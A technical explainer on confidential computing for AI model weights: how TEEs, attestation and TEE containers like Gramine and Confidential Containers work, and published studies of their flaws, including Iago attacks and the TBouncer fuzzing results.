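# Protecting AI model weights from a hostile host: trusted execution environments, TEE containers and their known failures

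## What a trusted execution environment promises, and against whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region of a computer that can prove to an outsider what code it started with. The machine's other software cannot read or change its memory. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to compute on somebody else's hardware without exposing their data to its owner. The industry calls this confidential computing. In confidential inference, an AI model runs inside TEEs, and the company operating the machines sees neither the users' data nor the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

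### Why the secrets have to be in the clear

A model server is, in outline, a simple program. It loads the weights into memory when it starts and keeps them there, unchanged, for as long as it runs. A prompt arrives as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The server combines the numbers representing those tokens with the weights, layer by layer, to produce the next token, then adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process. For each conversation it also keeps intermediate results in memory, which it can discard once the answer ends. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte.

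Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk and the prompt on the network, but the machine must decrypt both to run inference. On a normal server, the host can then copy them. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of inference. "Host" here means everything outside the TEE that the machine's operator controls: the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), the devices, and the software that decides which programs run where. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describe the traditional host's access to a virtual machine's data as unlimited.

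### Who hides what from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties to the computation. The model owner trained the model, or adapted someone else's, and wants to keep the weights and the architecture (the layout of the mathematical operations) secret from everyone else. The data owner sends the prompts and wants to keep both the prompts and the answers private. The service provider runs the machines and has no secrets of its own to protect, but wants to be able to credibly assure the other two that it cannot see theirs.

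One organisation can hold two of these roles, which changes who the adversary is. If a developer installs its model in a customer's own data centre, the customer is both data owner and host, so only the weights need protection from the host. If a company serves its own model from its own servers, only the users' data needs that protection. A system can also protect one without the other. For example, a provider that decrypts prompts before passing them into the TEE protects only the weights.

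### What the hardware does

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's standards group, defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view data in use, alter it, or alter the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the mechanisms: memory that even the operating system's kernel cannot reach, disabled debugging, and a signed proof of what is running.

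AMD's version for virtual machines, SEV-SNP, encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes how an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates each key and never releases it in readable form, so a hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets ciphertext.

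Even when a virtual machine's memory is encrypted, the hypervisor still controls the tables that map the machine's addresses to physical memory. Without knowing the key, it could restore an old copy of a page or map two addresses to the same page. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table recording who owns each page and where it belongs, and the hardware checks accesses against it. Under the resulting rule, as AMD (2020) states it, a virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

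Debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces let someone look inside a running program. On an SEV-SNP machine, a policy setting controls whether debugging is allowed. It must be off in production, and its value appears in the signed attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave in debug mode can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

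The protected program still interacts with the host, even though the host can't read its private memory. Network traffic and disk contents pass through unencrypted shared memory, so the program has to encrypt them first. The host also schedules the program, delivers its interrupts, emulates its devices and answers its requests.

### Which attackers the promise covers

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, an administrator of the host, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Chip vendors promise protection against the first two, but not against the more invasive physical attacks or the manufacturer, whose keys and firmware everything else depends on. Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company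 running the hypervisor usually also owns the building, so a customer who uses a TEE to avoid trusting the company's hypervisor must still trust the company not to tamper with the silicon.

Sources disagree about how well a TEE protects against a hostile administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for an attacker with complete control of every machine outside the TEE. ANSSI concludes that the technology is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and tells customers worried about this to pick a provider they trust or use their own hardware. The design paper describes what a TEE is meant to do, while ANSSI is looking at ten years of published breaks. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims for less than absolute secrecy. It wants to make the attack not "economically or logically viable", and concedes that states may judge viability differently.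 The weights of a leading model seem valuable enough for a state to consider the attack worthwhile.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A customer has to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Two designs divide the market, and they differ mostly in what their TCBs include.

An enclave protects part of one process. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, is the standard example. The developer splits a program in two and puts only the sensitive half in the enclave; the operating system stays outside. The TCB is then the processor, its firmware and the enclave's own code, which can be short enough for a person to review. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, a survey of the field, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) explain that somebody has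 to adapt existing software and identify every variable that needs protecting, and that a mistake can leak the secret to the host. In the first version of SGX, all the enclaves on a machine also shared about 128 megabytes of protected memory. A terabyte of weights is roughly eight thousand times that. Intel's second version handles memory more flexibly, and other developers have built frameworks that put a whole application inside an enclave, though ANSSI points out that this loses the advantage of a small TCB.

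A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects an entire virtual machine. The main examples are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. A CVM can run unmodified software because it contains the guest operating system, including its drivers and libraries, and usually the firmware that boots it. Intel's security specification for Linux guests counts the Intel platform, a special TDX software module and the guest's whole software stack as the trusted computing base (TCB), so a bug in the guest's kernel is inside the trust boundary. Kariuki, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* that TDX relies on the older SGX for its attestation. They propose nesting enclaves within a CVM to regain a small TCB while keeping the ordinary operating system.

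Cloud providers have mostly chosen CVMs. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists SEV-SNP as available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines* (2026) extends it to every classification level of US government data. The main reason is compatibility, and the slowdown seems tolerable. In an Intel benchmark of August 2026 that Microsoft reported, TDX machines kept 97% to 99% of normal performance on processor tests and 86% on a database, though these are the vendor's figures and are weak evidence about a model running on GPUs. Across confidential computing as a whole, ANSSI found in October 2025 that enclaves were still more common in commercial deployments, because they had been on sale for a decade, but it expected most future development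 to go into CVMs. For large models the choice is easier, because the protected boundary has to include GPUs somehow and enclaves have lacked support for them.

### From launch to decrypted weights

A TEE that nobody checks is of little use to a model owner, who would be sending the weights to a machine on the operator's word. Attestation replaces that word with a report, signed by a hardware-held key, that tells a remote party what the TEE started with. Key release means handing over a decryption key only after someone has checked the report. On SEV-SNP, with the weights already encrypted in ordinary storage, the sequence runs like this:

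1. The host copies a starting image into memory and launches it. The image typically holds firmware, a Linux kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's command line. It must contain no secrets, since anyone can take it apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside to be a generic "model loader and invoker" that works for many models.
2. The Secure Processor computes the measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the host loads. It works page by page, and each step takes in the result of the one before: mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ), where H is the hash function SHA-384. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in another order, gives a different final value.
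3. The remote party sends a random number. The guest creates a temporary key pair and requests a report, supplying a hash of the random number and its new public key. The Secure Processor puts that hash and the measurement in the report and signs it with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip.
4. The remote party follows the signature back to AMD's root certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects. It also checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the random number is its own.
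5. A key-management service encrypts the key for the weights with the guest's public key and sends it over. The host carries the message and cannot open it.
6. The guest fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the TEE.

The host can launch a tampered image, but that image will produce the wrong measurement and get no key. AMD describes attestation as delaying the decision about trust and delegating it to the guest's owner. The protection therefore depends on the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that if the provider running the machines also owns the key service, that provider can bypass the policy and decrypt the weights.

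A correct measurement identifies the code but does not show that it is safe, since a backdoored image also has a valid hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same audited source and compares the results, so that the expected measurement corresponds to code people have read. A data owner can check the same kind of report before sending a prompt. The measurement is taken at launch, so it does not cover files or code that the guest loads later unless the measured code checks them.

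### Confidentiality, integrity, freshness and availability

The word "secure" often covers separate properties that a TEE provides to very different degrees. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. A TEE provides this for memory and processor registers, but timing and memory-access patterns can still leak information, and AMD leaves software developers to defend against several of these side channels. Integrity means that outsiders cannot alter data or code unnoticed. SEV-SNP's page checks provide this for private memory against a hostile hypervisor.

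Freshness, the guarantee that data or a proof is the latest one and not a replay, is less consistently protected. The random number in the attestation sequence makes the report fresh, and AMD's rule about the last written value covers memory while the machine runs. Neither covers a file on the host's disk. Encryption and a signature can show that the file is genuine, but an older version would pass the same checks. Reshetova and Bilbao list freshness among the properties a host can attack in any data passing through its devices. The Confidential Computing Consortium calls integrity, rollback and replay attacks a "grey area", in scope for some vendors and out of scope for others. Intel says that TDX does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks.

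A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability, meaning that the service keeps running. The host allocates processor time and memory and can withhold either, or switch the machine off. Intel writes that protecting a guest from denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective" of TDX, and AMD takes the same position. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats blockchains as nearly the reverse case, in which many nodes keep the computation going but none of it is private by default. Availability is probably the right property for a model owner worried about theft to give up, since a host that shuts the machine down causes an outage but gets no weights. The remedy for outages is a second provider or spare machines. Keeping the key service separate from the cloud provider makes outages somewhat more likely, though, because, as ANSSI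 warns, a failure of either one, or of the link between them, then stops the whole system.

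## How TEE containers run ordinary software on a host they do not trust

To open a file, get more memory, read the clock or start another thread, an ordinary program makes a system call, which sends a request to the operating system's kernel, and waits for the answer. An enclave has no kernel of its own, and its code lacks the privileges to operate a disk or a network card. It therefore has to send such requests to the host's kernel, which is part of what the enclave is supposed to protect against.

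Intel's first development kit for SGX required programmers to define the calls between the enclave and the rest of the program. This is reasonable for a small program that protects a key, but much less so for a database or machine-learning server built on third-party libraries.

*Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, 2014) proposed putting the missing operating system inside the enclave. Haven, a prototype built at Microsoft Research, ran unmodified copies of SQL Server and the web server Apache on Intel's SGX emulator. The researchers wanted customers to be able to trust the cloud about as much as they would trust their own server in a locked cage at someone else's data centre, where the operator can cut the power but can't read the disk.

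Haven relied on a library operating system (library OS), a set of libraries that provide operating system services and load into the same protected memory as the program. Its library OS, a reworked version of Windows 8, handled the program's usual calls using only about 40 basic operations from the layer below, such as threads, memory and file access. A host can harm a protected program by returning false answers, which is called an Iago attack. To guard against this, Haven checked the values that came back from the host, and the narrow interface left fewer of them to check. Haven also encrypted private data before sending it out of the enclave.

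The work also influenced the hardware. The original SGX design fixed an enclave's memory when the enclave started, which is unworkable for ordinary programs. Under the revised specification, the host can offer a new page after startup, but the enclave has to accept it before anything can use it.

### What counts as a TEE container

Haven's successors are called TEE containers. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as middleware that shields applications from malicious operating systems and orchestration layers. Under the paper's definition, a TEE container must run an application without requiring anyone to change or recompile its code, and it should accept the standard container format, which consists of an image (the program with all the files it needs) and a configuration file.

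A TEE container runs an existing Linux program without modification. Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial*, for instance, shows how to run a model in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, inside an SGX enclave without changing the application or its scripts. Development kits, by contrast, require the programmer to rewrite the application. Compiler tools such as Glamdring split a program automatically, but a person has to annotate the source code first. Language runtimes accept only programs in a particular form: MesaPy runs Python, and Twine runs WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that the developer has to compile to.

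### A library operating system in the enclave

Liu and colleagues found three open-source systems of this kind still active in February 2026: Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos. Each intercepts the program's system calls. The library OS can answer some of them itself, such as a request for the process ID. For those that need the host, a small piece of code called a stub leaves the enclave, makes the request and brings back the result. The host may receive a different request from the one the program made. For example, a library OS can turn a plain "read" into a "read from this position" because it tracks the position itself.

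TEE containers vary enormously in how much they narrow the interface to the host. *Understanding TEE Containers, Easy to Use?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) counted the system calls that each container supported and exposed to the host as of June 2021. Gramine, then called Graphene-SGX, supported 161 and exposed 42. SGX-LKL supported 267 and exposed 7. Ryoan, which has no library OS, forwarded all 279 that it supported. The counts are only a rough guide to safety, since a single badly checked call can be enough for an attack, but they give some idea of how much checking each design requires.

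The three systems also assign processes to enclaves differently. Gramine and Mystikos give each process its own enclave, so two processes can share memory only outside their enclaves, where the host can interfere. Occlum puts all its processes in one enclave. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which data passed between processes about ten times as fast in Occlum as in Gramine, but the hardware does not isolate Occlum's processes from one another.

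### A whole kernel in a confidential virtual machine

Confidential Containers (CoCo) is an open-source project that solves the problem of the missing kernel by running containers in confidential virtual machines, each with an ordinary Linux kernel inside the boundary. It works with Kubernetes, the most common container orchestrator, and builds on Kata Containers, which runs containers inside virtual machines. Kubernetes groups containers that work closely together into pods, and CoCo starts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine.

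Confidential Containers' *Design Overview* describes the choice to protect whole pods as a compromise. Protecting each container separately would send traffic between cooperating containers through the host. Protecting a whole Kubernetes machine would bring the cluster's management software into the trusted computing base. Protecting the pod keeps the shared network inside the TEE and allows the same guest image to be used for every customer, which makes the image easier to check.

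Kata normally downloads a container image on the host and passes the files into the virtual machine, so the host sees them all. In CoCo, a component on the host intercepts the download and hands the job to software in the guest, which fetches and unpacks the image there. If the image is encrypted, the guest first has to pass attestation and get the key from Trustee, the project's key-release service. CoCo also inherits an agent inside the virtual machine that, as Edgeless Systems describes the design, takes management commands from Kata's software on the host. Kata's developers built Kata to protect the host from the guest, so CoCo has to make this channel safe for the guest.

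The guest kernel handles the program's system calls itself, but it still needs disks and a network. It gets them through VirtIO, a standard for virtual devices. The guest's driver writes a request containing an address and a length to memory shared with the host, and the host carries out the request and reports the result. The tested version of CoCo has five VirtIO devices: a disk, a network card, a console, a shared file system and a socket for communicating with the host.

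With the virtual-machine design, the host has far fewer kinds of request to answer than with a library OS, but the guest kernel and its drivers join the trusted computing base. The two designs are starting to mix. Gramine-TDX, for example, boots Gramine's library OS in an Intel confidential virtual machine and uses VirtIO to reach the host. Liu and colleagues report that Gramine and Mystikos do not support communication with GPUs, which gives the virtual-machine design a practical advantage for large models. NVIDIA uses Kata, Trustee and related open-source components to build its reference architecture for protecting models on untrusted infrastructure.

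### Following one read of an encrypted file

Suppose a program needs to read a few kilobytes from the middle of a large encrypted file on the host's disk, and the TEE already holds the decryption key.

Gramine encrypts each file separately, in 4-kilobyte chunks. Every chunk has its own key and authentication code, a short value that reveals tampering. Gramine arranges these keys and codes in a tree, which it also encrypts and stores in chunks. Each tree chunk can hold the keys and codes of 96 data chunks and 32 tree chunks below it. The first chunk of the file holds the key and code for the root of the tree, and Gramine checks any piece of data by working down from there. A terabyte file would have about 244 million data chunks, but Gramine would pass through at most six tree chunks to reach any of them.

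CoCo encrypts the whole disk. In the project's guide, *Secure mount with Block Device*, the guest opens a virtual disk with dm-crypt, the Linux kernel's standard disk encryption, and uses an ordinary file system on top.

| Step | What the host sees | What the host supplies | What the TEE checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gramine:** open the file | File name, size and access time | Access to the stored file | Whether its own configuration lists the location as encrypted |
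| Fetch the first chunk | A read at the start of the file | A random value for deriving the key, an authentication code and ciphertext | The code, and that the path stored inside matches the one requested |
| Fetch the tree chunks | Which chunks Gramine wants | Ciphertext | Each chunk's code, taken from the chunk above |
| Fetch the data chunk | Its position in the file | Ciphertext | Its code, taken from the tree |
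| Give the data to the program | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing further |
| **CoCo:** open the file and request a read | Nothing, if the guest already has the data in memory | Nothing | Ordinary file permissions, in the guest kernel |
| Request disk blocks | Block numbers, amount and timing | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Receive the blocks | The same ciphertext it stores | Ciphertext, with a length and a status | The driver must check that the reply fits the request |
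| Decrypt and give the data to the program | Nothing | Nothing | By default, nothing; with the integrity option, a tag for each disk sector |

Gramine copies each chunk of a file into the enclave before checking it, so the host can't change the contents between the check and the use. If a check fails, Gramine marks the file as corrupted and blocks further operations on it.

CoCo's default integrity protection is weaker. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) explains that dm-crypt doesn't check integrity unless the user asks it to. A host that alters the ciphertext can't choose what the program will read, but the program may receive scrambled data without an error. Adding dm-integrity fixes this. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page says that it stores a tag with each sector and uses a journal to keep the two consistent after a crash. CoCo's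 guide leaves dm-integrity off by default and warns that it slows disk access by more than 30%. Liu and colleagues say that CoCo uses authentication tags on writable file systems, but this seems to be true only of installations that turn dm-integrity on.

The host can interfere with the opening of an encrypted disk. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reported a flaw in how several confidential systems used LUKS2, the disk format in CoCo's example. An attacker with write access to the disk could exploit the flaw. The maintainers of the disk-encryption tool released a partial fix, and the CoCo project said its affected code was not in production use.

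Both systems keep the contents secret in this example. Gramine reveals more to the host about which file the program requests, but it verifies every byte the host returns. Neither can detect whether the host has restored an older copy of the file between two runs, which is a failure of freshness.

### Three layers of the boundary

Liu and colleagues divide the boundary into three layers. The first is the operating-system interface, which consists of forwarded system calls in a library OS and VirtIO devices in CoCo. In both designs, the host receives requests and returns values that the software inside the TEE has to check.

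The second layer is encrypted input and output. The hardware encrypts only memory, so this job falls to the TEE container. The four systems handle stored data differently. Gramine encrypts files, CoCo encrypts disks, and Occlum has a protected file system inside the enclave. Mystikos offers several file systems, including an unprotected one for exchanging data with the host. TEE containers often leave the encryption of network traffic to the application.

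The third layer is orchestration. Kubernetes and the software under it set the image, the command to run, the environment variables, the attached storage and the number of copies. These settings affect what the program does, and the host can change them without touching the TEE's memory. Liu and colleagues tested confidential containers under Kubernetes and found that the low-level isolation was intact, but weaknesses in the orchestration layer undermined the protection.

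### How TBouncer tests the boundary

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes or wrong results. Existing fuzzers for the Linux kernel mostly send system calls from a program to the kernel. For a TEE container, it matters more to test how the program handles the kernel's replies, because the kernel is the attacker. A fuzzer on the host can't observe this because it can't see inside the container.

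TBouncer, the analyser that Liu and colleagues built, therefore has two parts. One runs as an application inside the TEE container and makes system calls, using a modified version of a standard Linux test collection. The other runs on the host, records what arrives there, and can send back altered results. For CoCo it also alters the data that virtual devices return. The two parts coordinate through a file in a shared folder, and TBouncer compares their logs. If a value that the container should have blocked or corrected appears unchanged in both logs, the container did not check it properly.

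The host part also has to identify which requests come from the container under test. TBouncer therefore puts all of the container's processes in one Linux control group, which new child processes join automatically.

The tests ran for two hours on each library-OS system, with few new findings after the first hour, and for 24 hours on CoCo, with few after the first twelve. According to the paper's setup section, the SGX systems ran on an Intel i7-1065G7, a laptop processor, with 32 gigabytes of memory, and CoCo ran on AMD and Intel server processors with 488 gigabytes. But according to a later section, every experiment ran on the Intel server.

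| System | Version | Interfaces covered | New bugs | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramine | 1.5 | 169 of 169 system calls | 1 | 1 |
| Occlum | 0.30 | 158 of 163 system calls | 8 | 1 |
| Mystikos | 0.13.0 | 179 of 203 system calls | 2 | 0 |
| CoCo | 0.11.0 | 248 of 248 system calls, 5 of 5 VirtIO devices | 1 | 1 |

The study reports six attack vectors, twelve new bugs and three CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The vectors are false system-call results, untrusted shared memory, resource exhaustion, manipulated device transfers, replayed file snapshots and abuse of the orchestration interface. It is unclear whether the twelve bugs include the CVEs. They do according to the introduction, but the tables of findings number them separately, which would make fifteen. The developers of all four systems confirmed the risks, and according to the paper, its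 examples have since been fixed, mitigated, discussed or made public.

Several of Occlum's eight bugs are places where its library OS behaves differently from Linux, and it is not clear that a host could exploit all of them, so Occlum is not necessarily eight times as dangerous as Gramine.

The coverage figures leave out five calls in Occlum and 24 in Mystikos, which were not tested systematically because the developers added them themselves and there is no standard specification to test them against. CoCo's 248 system calls go to the guest kernel, which is inside the TEE, so the five devices are the better measure of its boundary with the host. A device counts as covered if TBouncer exercised it, but its driver can still mishandle a combination of values that was never tested. Liu and colleagues counted interfaces because it is hard to measure how much of the code a test has run inside a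 TEE. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the depth of the testing unknown.

The study covers four open-source systems on x86 processors and leaves out closed products, inactive projects and Arm hardware. The software versions it examined are also somewhat old. Gramine had reached version 1.8 by October 2024, so a finding about version 1.5 may not apply to the version an operator would install today.

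### The 2021 predecessor

Much of the same team had tried this before with a fuzzer called TECUZZER. In 2021 Liu and colleagues surveyed 15 TEE containers, counting two versions of Occlum separately, all of which ran on SGX or supported it. Their definition of a TEE container was looser and included systems that recompile unmodified source code. They analysed eight in detail and ran TECUZZER on seven, since the public code of the eighth did not work. The fuzzer covered 35 system calls that an earlier survey had ranked as most important and ten others chosen at random. Two security professionals also spent three months reviewing the systems by hand.

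They reported nine weaknesses and concluded that none of the containers met its own goals. That verdict is probably too harsh for a model owner's purposes. Four of the nine weaknesses concern containers that promise to confine a hostile program inside the enclave, and an owner who runs its own server code doesn't need that promise, though a user who sends private prompts to somebody else's server code might need it.

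The 2026 study tests far more of each interface and adds storage, orchestration and virtual machines, but it has less on side channels and hostile programs inside the TEE. Of the eight systems in the 2021 analysis, only Gramine and Occlum were still active and open-source by February 2026. The 2021 analysis did not test virtual-machine containers, and TBouncer's results for that design come from one system, CoCo.

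## Iago attacks: when the host gives false answers

The host's kernel can't read or change an enclave's memory, but it can choose how to reply to the program's requests. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) named this problem and defined it as a malicious kernel manipulating the return values of system calls to make a protected process act against its own interests. The name comes from the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, who ruins Othello through what he tells him.

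Checkoway and Shacham's threat model assumes an ordinary program with ordinary libraries. A protection system stops the kernel from accessing the program's memory, but the kernel still handles system calls and can return any value. They focused on single numbers, such as the byte count that a "read" call returns, and excluded the data that the call delivers and denial of service.

The paper is older than SGX. Its main reference point is Overshadow, a 2008 system in which a hypervisor encrypts a program's memory whenever the operating system accesses it. The researchers ran their experiments on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel. They did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself, which might handle some of the system calls specially.

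### Broken services and misused answers

Ports and Garfinkel, two of Overshadow's developers, had already examined a related problem in *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems* (2008), that of an operating system whose services stop behaving as specified. The system could grant the same lock to two threads, so that both change the same data at once. It could answer a web server's request for its home page with the file that holds the server's private key. It could also misdirect messages between processes, turn back the clock, supply predictable random numbers or report an error that never happened.

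Ports and Garfinkel proposed checking the operating system's answers, but only for safety. For a lock, the check would confirm that no other thread holds it, but not that the system grants locks promptly or fairly. They argued that checking a service is often easier than providing it. Overshadow, for example, took under 20,000 lines of code, while a typical operating system has millions. This approach did not work for some answers. They saw little alternative to a trusted source for time and randomness, and a program cannot tell whether a "network unreachable" error is real.

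In the 2008 examples, the service fails to do what its documentation promises. Checkoway and Shacham showed that a kernel can also do harm when a program uses a return value for something that has little to do with its documented meaning. Checking the value against that meaning can miss these attacks.

Their first example is the process number, which the kernel assigns to each running process. The Apache web server handled encrypted connections in several child processes, all copied from one parent and starting with the same pool of random data. Each child mixed in its process number and the time so that its random values would differ from the others'. A hostile kernel can give two children the same number and time, so that they produce the same random values. In the most common configuration of the period, the server's random value was its only protection against someone replaying a recorded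 connection, so an instruction to transfer money once could take effect several times. Ports and Garfinkel had proposed a separate, secure process number to ensure that signals reached the right process. It would not have helped here, because Apache relied on the ordinary number never repeating, which no operating system guarantees.

The other example is the memory allocator, the part of the C library that hands out memory to the rest of the program. It asks the kernel for more space, receives an address and writes its bookkeeping there. It did not check whether the address overlapped memory already in use, because an honest kernel would not return such an address. A malicious kernel could therefore get the program to overwrite the part of its memory that records which code to run next. Checkoway and Shacham used this to take over a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes. They also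 got a test server from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to reveal its private key.

### Is isolation enough?

In the 2013 paper, Checkoway and Shacham argued that even perfect isolation does not secure an existing program. Isolation turns the kernel and the program into peers that exchange messages much as two machines on a network do, but existing programs trust their kernel. Checkoway and Shacham also drew the stronger conclusion that software meant to run safely on an untrusted kernel will have to be designed for that purpose.

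The premise about peers holds for enclaves, though the hardware prevents the host from doing some things, such as adding memory to an SGX enclave without its consent. In a confidential virtual machine, the peers are the guest kernel and the host's hypervisor and devices, and the guest's drivers must handle the false answers.

Cui, Zhao and Lie point out in *Emilia* (2021) that a program is vulnerable to an Iago attack only if it fails to check a return value from the kernel and then uses it unsafely. They built a fuzzer, also called Emilia, to measure how often this happens. It sits between a program and an ordinary Linux kernel and replaces the kernel's return values, one field at a time. The replacements are random numbers, extreme values, and values chosen from comparisons in the program's source code. Emilia then looks for crashes caused by memory corruption.

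In 80 hours of testing on 17 programs and libraries, including OpenSSH, Apache, Redis and the Chromium browser, Cui and colleagues found 51 vulnerabilities. Seven were in glibc, the C library that most Linux programs share. Only WolfSSH, a small library for encrypted logins, had none. They sorted the flaws by what a program would need to know to recognise the false answer:

| The false answer | Example | Found | Remedy |
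|---|---|---|---|
| Is never valid | A negative number that is not a real error code | 1 | Compare it with a fixed list |
| Conflicts with the request | More bytes "read" than the program asked for | 41 | Compare it with the request |
| Conflicts with earlier calls | An event notice carrying different data from what the program registered | 6 | Keep a record of earlier calls, or change the program |
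| Alters a message between parts of the program | A changed number in a pipe between two threads | 1 | Authenticate the channel |
| Misreports something outside the program | A wrong file size | 2 | Protect such information cryptographically, or stop relying on it |

The 42 flaws in the first two rows (82.4%) need only a stateless check, which requires no record of earlier calls. The byte count returned by "read" accounts for 27 of them. In a typical case involving a similar call, OpenSSH used the returned length as a position in a buffer without first checking that it was inside the buffer.

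This result weakens the stronger conclusion of the 2013 paper. Software between the program and the host can make such checks once for every program, so the programs don't need to be redesigned. But the 82.4% is a share of only the flaws that corrupt memory and cause a crash. Apache's repeated process number causes no crash, and Cui and colleagues call flaws of that sort ad hoc and hard to detect automatically. Their count of flaws is also a minimum, because Emilia did not vary the programs' other inputs and skipped 74 calls for threads, memory and signals that protection systems usually handle specially. The modest conclusion, that isolation alone is not enough, seems sound. The stronger one seems wrong for most memory errors but may still be right for answers that a program uses in unexpected ways.

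### Flaws in the layer that does the checking

The software that forwards system calls to the host is the natural place to check the host's answers, but it often lacks such checks. Cui and colleagues reviewed the code of six such layers, three general-purpose and three built for a single application. They found no checks on error codes in any of them. Only Graphene-SGX (now Gramine) handled all the answers that conflict with the request or with earlier calls. In Google's Asylo, a development kit for enclaves, they found two places where the code copied as much data as the host had sent, even if the program had set aside less room. Google fixed both by comparing the two sizes.

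In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) looked at the whole interface between an enclave and its surroundings. They read the code of eight open-source runtimes, including Graphene-SGX and development kits from Intel, Microsoft and Google, and found 35 flaws of ten kinds. One kind, found in five of the eight runtimes, allowed Iago attacks.

One of these flaws was in the attestation code of Microsoft's Open Enclave. The code requested a report's size from the host twice, allocated memory based on the first answer and passed the second to the program. If the second answer was larger, the program could read past the end of the report, and in a test this exposed up to 10 kilobytes of the enclave's memory. In SGX-LKL, a library OS, the host could overstate how many bytes it had written to a file. A program that used this number to track its position could then send out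 secret data stored after the intended text.

Most of the other kinds of flaw involve what the host passes in when it calls the enclave, so a runtime that checks only the replies to system calls would miss them. Several runtimes accepted a pointer from the host without checking that it pointed outside the enclave. Intel's kit did not reset a processor flag that controls the direction of certain memory operations, so the host could set the flag and make them run backwards over other data. Intel fixed this with a security update. The review led to five CVEs, and Van Bulck and colleagues worked with the maintainers on fixes for the problems they reported.

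Fixes can introduce new errors. Intel changed how its kit handles text strings to close a leak, and Microsoft appears to have adopted the same approach. But Microsoft's version left out the zero byte that marks the end of a string, so a program could run past the end and corrupt memory. Memory-safe languages do not remove the problem. Fortanix wrote its enclave runtime in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but the function that checks pointers still had an arithmetic overflow.

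### What the 2026 study found

Liu and colleagues grouped TBouncer's operating-system findings by service. Many of the findings concern Occlum:

- In memory management, Occlum returned stray values where Linux guarantees zeros after the end of a file mapped into memory, and it let the program change them. It also granted write access to mappings that should have been read-only.
- In file handling, it reported success for two requests that Linux refuses. One was to read a link into a buffer of size zero, and the other was to copy data into a file that the program had not opened for writing.
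- In communication between processes, the size it reported for a block of shared memory could differ from the size it had allocated.

In these cases, the wrong answers come from Occlum's own library OS, inside the enclave, rather than from the host. The study's summary lists nine findings as Iago flaws, and seven of them are Occlum bugs. This use of the label is broader than in the 2013 paper, where a malicious kernel has to choose the answer. Liu and colleagues reason that such departures from Linux let a malicious host subvert the program. That may be true in some cases, but only if the program first makes one of these unusual requests. The remedy is also different, because checking the host's answers does not fix a mistake in the library.

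The finding about Gramine is much closer to the original concern. Processes use semaphores, which are shared counters, to take turns with a resource. Gramine keeps the semaphores that processes share outside their enclaves, where the host can change them. This is essentially the broken lock that Ports and Garfinkel described in 2008. Gramine's developers document the limitation and have no way to intercept access to the memory that holds these semaphores. A program that runs as a single process doesn't need them.

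Two systems had problems with resource exhaustion. Occlum lets a program set up two event monitors that watch each other, which causes a deadlock, and it does not limit how deeply monitors can nest. In Mystikos, a program can crash if it exceeds its configured memory limits. These faults threaten only availability, but they would matter more if a remote user could trigger them with a carefully chosen request.

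In Confidential Containers (CoCo), the system calls that Liu and colleagues tested behaved correctly because the guest kernel answers them. The weakness was in the VirtIO drivers. Linux's network driver read the length of a key from the device without checking it, a flaw that received a CVE because it could lead the driver to access memory outside the intended area. Some drivers also gave the device a pointer to the guest's memory. The pointer revealed the guest's randomised memory layout, and altering it might let the host run its own code in the guest.

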